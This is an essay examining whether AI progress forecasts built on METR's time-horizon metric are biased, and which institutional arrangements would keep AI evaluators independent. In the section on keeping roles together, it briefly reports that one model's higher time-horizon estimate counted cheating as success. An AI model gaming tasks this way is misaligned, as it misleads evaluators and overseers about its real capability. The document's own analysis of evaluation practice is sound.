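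The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took that assessment to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of the forecasters now expected that in 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers working alone to the best human researchers working without AI. They estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which had been too fast on other measures.

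If METR's estimate is right, the August model's forecasts were far too cautious. But the forecasters named METR's report as the biggest influence on their new dates, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecasters also used the new dates to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development. The revision therefore suits their mission, although they published possible explanations for their model's failure and asked readers to correct mistakes.

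### Scoring a forecast on the forecaster's own metric

Most of these underestimates are evidence against exaggeration only if the later measurements are sound. When a group builds a metric, forecasts from it and then scores the forecast on the same metric, the forecast can appear correct even if the group is wrong about AI.

Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every 3.5 months on a group's tasks but every ten months on ordinary software work, and the group forecasts a doubling every seven months. After nine months, the forecast is for a 2.4-fold rise. The group measures a sixfold rise on its own tasks and concludes that it was too cautious. On ordinary work the rise is only

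2^(9/10) ≈ 1.9 times,

so the same forecast was too high. The faster the metric inflates, the more modest the old forecast looks.

Some flaws in a metric don't have this effect. If the human baselines are all too slow by the same factor, the error cancels out, and the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends below the one-hour horizon where the forecast starts. Flaws that grow over time are the dangerous ones. If AI companies train each new model more heavily on the kinds of tasks that METR can score automatically, METR's measurements could rise much faster than AI's usefulness on other tasks.

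The same error can affect the AI Futures Project's forecasts, even though the group has no time horizon metric of its own. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, and the median date for AI to replace human researchers was February 2027. Extrapolating instead from AI company staff's estimates of how much the tools speed them up gave mid-2028. That method is also imperfect, because people tend to overestimate the speed-up, but the two dates are more than a year apart.

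Sarma and colleagues concluded that the whole field lacks both resolved forecasts to show how reliable forecasters are and independent validation of its influential models. They recommended systematically comparing predictions with outcomes, as climate modellers and economic forecasters do.

### Outcomes that other people measured

Data from inside AI companies make the forecasts look much too high. Naam compared an extrapolation from METR's chart with real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation, which used Epoch AI's index to estimate horizons for newer models, put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

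METR did not make that extrapolation, so its own forecast deserves a separate check. Horizons at 80% are about five times shorter than at 50%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon corresponds to about 12 minutes. Eighteen months of growth at METR's headline rate gives

12 × 2^(18/7) ≈ 71 minutes.

Even the forecast that was too slow on METR's metric is six to eight times too high on the companies' figures.

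This comparison measures the height of the trend, not its slope. Real work may already have been harder than METR's tasks by the same factor in February 2025. If so, the forecast could have the right slope and still miss by that factor. Naam has some evidence about slope, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, but it covers only four months at one company. Naam also responded to the objections that some of the tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

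AI 2027 does worse on the same data, with horizons 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. In its own grading, the AI Futures Project had found the scenario only a third to a half too fast. Both results can be correct, because the project compared rates of progress over a range of quantities, while Naam compared levels on one of them. Naam's comparison would have been more useful to someone planning to hand real work to an AI in 2026.

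Sales suggest faster progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion by early 2026. Customers have no stake in whether METR's measurements show rapid progress. But revenue also depends on price, marketing and how quickly firms adopt a product, so it can't be converted into a doubling time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a partial check on METR because it combines many benchmarks that other people made. When the index launched, five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is closer to METR's recent trend than to its headline trend. That conversion came from comparing the two metrics, so their match before the launch is not independent evidence. Only the index's continued rise since then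 further supports METR's trend, and AI companies may train for many of the benchmarks in the index.

Forecasters with no connection to METR have also moved their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. METR had not yet published its graph. The revision shows that rapid progress surprised people who had no stake in the time horizon, but nobody can score either forecast yet.

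### Economic and climate forecasters

Research on economists suggests that wanting publicity leads them to make bold forecasts, though not necessarily optimistic or pessimistic ones. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled forecasters whose pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the publicity they win by being right.

Suppose ten forecasters agree that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 0% and a 20% chance of being 4%. Those who get it right share the publicity equally. If all ten predict 2%, each can expect 6% of the publicity. One who switches to 4% has a 20% chance of getting all of it. The forecasters therefore spread out until six predict 2%, two predict 0% and two predict 4%, when each expects 10% and nobody gains by switching. Four of them then publish a forecast they consider unlikely, even though all ten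 hold the same beliefs.

Twenty years of American growth forecasts fitted the model. The forecasters whose employers had the most to gain from publicity made forecasts furthest from the average, even though the average forecast was more accurate than almost any individual forecaster's.

Checking only whether a group's forecasts are too high on average could therefore miss the effect of publicity. A better sign would be forecasts unusually far from other people's, with large errors in both directions. AI 2027 fits this description better than METR's headline forecast, since METR led with the slower of its two rates. The economists' model also gives a reason to distrust the records of famous forecasters, because a check limited to well-known groups favours those whose bold forecasts happened to come true. If AI progress had stalled in the summer of 2025, far fewer people would have heard of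 METR's graph or written about how well it had predicted.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, had more often understated the effects of warming than overstated them. Sea level, for instance, had risen faster than the central projections. Brysse and colleagues attributed this to professional norms of restraint, which make scientists more afraid of overstating a danger than of understating it. The paper relied on selected cases, and one of its authors, Michael Oppenheimer, had worked on the international climate assessments it discussed.

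METR's decision to lead with seven months and put three to five months in a note could reflect the same restraint. If so, low forecasts don't prove that a group is unbiased. Its mission might push its forecasts up while fear of looking alarmist pushes them down, and the error would show only the net effect. Climate scientists could also check their forecasts against tide gauges and satellites, which measured sea level independently of anyone's predictions, but METR doesn't yet have an equally independent measure for its forecasts.

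A habit of understatement would also have to show up more than once. METR's headline, Epoch AI's trend, Cotra's January forecast and the AI Futures Project's August model were all too low by the groups' own measurements. If each had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance of all four being too low would have been one in 16. But all four were too low because of the same acceleration in 2025 and 2026, so they are closer to one independent miss than to four.

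## Whether design and forecasting should be separated

When METR forecasts from its own metric and then scores the forecast on the same metric, even a good forecasting record is weaker evidence than it should be. An obvious remedy is for the people who build a metric to publish only the measurements, and for somebody else to interpret them and decide how far to extend the trend.

### What separation could fix

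Separating design from forecasting would help most with choices that forecasters make after the measurements are made. For the time horizon, the most important choice is which years to fit. Going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones takes 7.4 doublings, which is a little over four years at METR's original headline rate but about 27 months (7.4 × 3.6) at its latest rate. An outside forecaster would have no well-known graph of its own to defend, and so one less reason to prefer the faster, more striking rate.

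Separating design from forecasting would not correct a biased choice of tasks. If METR's tasks come from fields where AI improves unusually fast, an outsider who fits the trend line correctly will still overestimate how fast AI will improve at other work. Readers might trust that forecast more because two organisations would seem to agree, although one had used the other's numbers.

Leicht would instead separate running evaluations from campaigning for laws that require them. Leicht also wants somebody to judge whether each alarming result shows that the model itself is dangerous or only warns about later models. Evaluators might exceed their mandate by making that judgement, so a neutral body could combine the results of several groups and make it instead. Outsiders could then check whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

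This plan would weaken the incentive to find dangers that call for more testing. But Leicht's evaluators would be businesses, and Leicht acknowledges that commercial customers pay for a narrower range of tests than safety-minded donors do. Probably no customer would have paid for the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind METR's original graph.

### How far apart the roles already are

METR once planned to leave much of the work to others. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early statement in which METR made the science of evaluation its top priority and hoped to build test procedures that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude.

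METR has since taken on more roles. Its *Progress Report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whether the AI industry poses a near-term risk of losing control of its models. METR planned to base these on its own tests, extrapolation, evidence of real-world effects and information from the companies. It was also advising companies on their safety policies.

Forecasting is already partly separate from design, because the AI Futures Project builds its forecasts on METR's data. Its forecasters have since added methods that do not use time horizons. That was probably easier for them than it would have been for METR, whose reputation depends on the metric. But the two groups have close ties and similar beliefs about AI, so the separation does little to protect the forecasts from those beliefs.

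People with no ties to METR have gone further using its published code and data. ErnestScribbler reworked the human times, and Nguyen and Fithian replaced the curve. Neither reanalysis required METR to give up any role. Outside reanalysis is an easy way to get much of the benefit of separation, but it usually comes after the headline figure has spread.

### The case for keeping the roles together

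Designers often know a metric's limits better than anyone else. METR estimated two time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the higher one counted cheating as success. METR's staff knew not to rely on the higher figure, but a forecaster who received only that figure would have drawn an absurd trend.

However, the designers published that warning, and Kwa's list of limitations is also public, so an outsider who reads both knows most of what matters. The designers' knowledge is therefore a stronger reason for them to document the metric thoroughly than to make the forecasts themselves.

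Outsiders can also be careless, as Sequoia was when it extended METR's trend to century-long tasks. Rules that bind METR can't make investors more careful. METR had already published a more cautious forecast, so a designer's forecast evidently doesn't prevent bad ones. But without it, readers would have had less to compare Sequoia's forecast with.

Skilled people are also scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, worried that there may be too few technical experts for strict rules on independence. Recent employees of AI companies who cannot lead an audit, for instance, might still do a narrow technical job within it. Three METR employees and Epoch AI's director were among the paper's many authors, so some people who would have to follow such rules helped write the proposal. A new forecasting group would probably recruit from the same network as METR and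 might share its expectations.

A stricter separation, in which one group designs the tests and another runs them, could make evaluators less independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics, because otherwise a company could have them check only what it had selected. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies 12 African evaluation projects and distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computers, money and model access needed to run it. Projects that controlled only the design were at most partly independent. If METR designed tasks but left another organisation to run them, it would depend on that organisation's goodwill.

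*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how two American heart associations let experts with ties to a relevant company discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. As a similar compromise, METR's researchers could explain their data to an outside panel and let it choose the main forecast. The panel would still need members who disagree with one another about AI, because otherwise their shared views could bias the forecast instead.

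### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's experience suggests that separating rating from advising may matter more than separating design from forecasting. Its annual Doing Business report ranked countries by how well their regulations suited private firms. The Bank chose the criteria, collected the data and published the rankings, and it also helped governments design business regulation. Stevenson wrote in *Out of Business* that countries could climb the rankings by cutting red tape, strengthening investors' rights or making labour more "flexible". A government that followed the Bank's advice could therefore hope for a better score from the Bank, and its rise would help promote both the index and the advice.

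China was set to fall from 78th place to 85th in the 2018 edition of *Doing Business*, but staff changed the data and it stayed at 78th. The World Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, the investigators found that the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed for a change in the report's methodology to raise China's score. They also blamed pressure from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers, according to AP's *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021). The investigators found that the Bank's leaders had also pressed staff to alter data about some other governments. Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role.

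The irregularities were reported internally in June 2020, more than two years after that edition appeared. The Bank paused the next report and ordered reviews and audits. In September 2021 it ended Doing Business, and the World Bank (2021) promised a new approach to assessing the business climate. The Bank kept this work in-house and began publishing a replacement, Business Ready, in 2024.

The World Bank's Doing Business report made no forecasts, so separating design from forecasting would not have protected it. The pressure on its staff concerned particular countries' data and came from leaders who also had to manage the Bank's relations with governments. The closest parallel in AI would be a company that objects to its model's score. A measuring group could guard against this by keeping the staff who negotiate access or sell services separate from the staff who score models. Epoch AI needs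 this separation more than METR does, because some of the companies it ranks are paying clients. No similar pressure on staff has come to light at either group.

Open data would also offer some protection. Anyone can recalculate a time horizon from METR's published results, so METR could not quietly change its formula to favour one company. But an outsider would find it much harder to notice that someone had altered the result of a single run.

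### AEF-1

Several organisations have proposed rules to keep AI evaluators independent, mostly with assessments of companies in mind. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published one such standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the evaluation nonprofit founded and chairs the forum. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, and METR has used the standard's checklist in assessments of AI companies.

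Evaluators who follow AEF-1 need enough access, computing power and time to test a model properly, and they must control their own methods and how their results are presented. Their pay cannot depend on what they find. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company whose model is being tested, or has an immediate relative who does, must recuse themselves. Evaluators must also disclose other potential conflicts of interest.

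These rules limit a company's influence over its evaluators, but Bak-Coleman found many gaps in them. The checklist covers people who work for the company or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not those who recently left or hope to join. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The checklist in that report did not mention his earlier job. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

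METR disclosed the job talks alongside the assessment, and its 2025 progress report introduced Cunningham as a former OpenAI data scientist. The checklist required less than METR disclosed, so a less candid evaluator could reveal less and still satisfy it. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

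Bak-Coleman also has strong views. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), calls the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity a "crank" claim. Someone with that view has reason to distrust groups that exist to warn of catastrophe. The gaps in the checklist are still real, and anyone can confirm them by comparing its wording with the journals' rules.

AEF-1 is much less useful to readers of a trend line. A researcher who has predicted rapid progress for years, owns no shares and takes no company money could easily meet its financial rules. Those rules also don't cover a measuring group's dependence on a donor. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries question an auditor's independence when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Coefficient Giving supplied over 95% of Epoch AI's itemised donations. Epoch AI breaks no such rule, because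 a donor isn't an audited client, but the comparison shows how large a dependence the existing rules can miss.

The AI Evaluator Forum's later letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter about business ties. It rules out embedding evaluators in AI companies with which they have other significant commercial business, which might exclude Epoch AI. It also calls for several evaluators with different viewpoints, who should be free to explain where their conclusions differ. That condition comes closer to addressing shared beliefs than any of AEF-1's financial rules. It would suit trend metrics well, since forecasters who disagree could all work from METR's data without needing a company to give them access.

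### A pooled fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that this contribution would be about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. A $50 million contribution would be more than twice Epoch AI's largest grant. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

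An assessor would then have less reason to please a particular company in the hope of being hired again. Companies would still control access to unreleased models, however, and a fund could not change what assessors believe. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest rotating assessors who work with a single company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that rotation can reduce bias from familiarity. Rotation would be awkward for a trend metric, because a new team that changed the tasks or the timing would make old and new models harder to compare. Rotating the forecasters would be much easier.

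A pooled fund could create a new problem if it paid for trend metrics, because most AI companies benefit when everyone's models look impressive. METR's donors want early warning of danger, and replacing them with the AI industry might not remove the incentive to report a steep trend.

### Independent verification organisations

A paper on independent verification organisations goes furthest in dividing the work. These would be licensed expert bodies that check whether AI systems meet set requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 under which organisations can apply for the status, although it does not oblige AI companies to use them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want to assign the main tasks to different bodies:

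- Lawmakers decide which risks need checking.
- A standards body sets the requirements for good tests.
- The verification organisations run the tests and report their findings.
- Regulators and courts decide what should follow.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund and that a separate administrator choose the evaluators. They distrust voluntary funding. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta for more money. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work and would not need to see the findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

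This would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator and end any direct payment for alarming results, but such results would still attract publicity. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes outside accreditation and funding, but through a single clearinghouse. Evaluators would then depend on one institution for both accreditation and income, which is a reason to prefer the separately governed fund that Kalkar and colleagues describe.

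Their plan comes closest of the three to separating the design of a metric from its interpretation, but it would be hard to apply to the time horizon because several of the bodies it requires do not exist. METR also rebuilt its metric twice in the 20 months after it published the first graph, because models kept becoming too capable for the tasks. If a standards committee had taken two years to approve new tasks, forecasters would have been left with a metric that no longer worked.

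Kalkar and colleagues have their own interests. They work for organisations in the evaluation business, and two of them run a project that tests AI in everyday use. They argue that verification should cover everyday use as well as catastrophic risks, which would increase demand for such tests. They also warn that evaluators and company staff move in the same circles and could form an ideological "monoculture". Their description of how beliefs can distort evaluations is still fair, and it applies to them as much as to METR.

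Kalkar and colleagues concede that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are "harder to identify and contain". Evaluators can't get rid of a belief the way they can sell shares. A rule that excluded everyone who expected rapid progress would leave the work to people who expected slow progress, and they have the opposite stake. Kalkar and colleagues therefore accept that evaluators will have opinions, and try to stop those opinions from deciding the result. They propose that evaluators record their plan before testing, explain any later changes, and keep a record connecting each finding to the evidence and analytical decisions behind it.

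They also borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, which can slip simulated cases into routine work to test their staff. A measuring group could similarly mix artificial results with a known doubling time into the real ones it gives its analysts. If the analysts usually reported a faster trend than the true one, the group would have found a bias without asking about anyone's beliefs. The test would catch bias in fitting the curve and choosing the years, but not in choosing the tasks, because someone else would already have chosen them.

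Fixing the analysis plan in advance would limit the same choices. Keeping test tasks secret makes it harder for companies to train for the test, which is a different problem, but does not fully solve it. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated the AI market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* and found that secrecy brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few.
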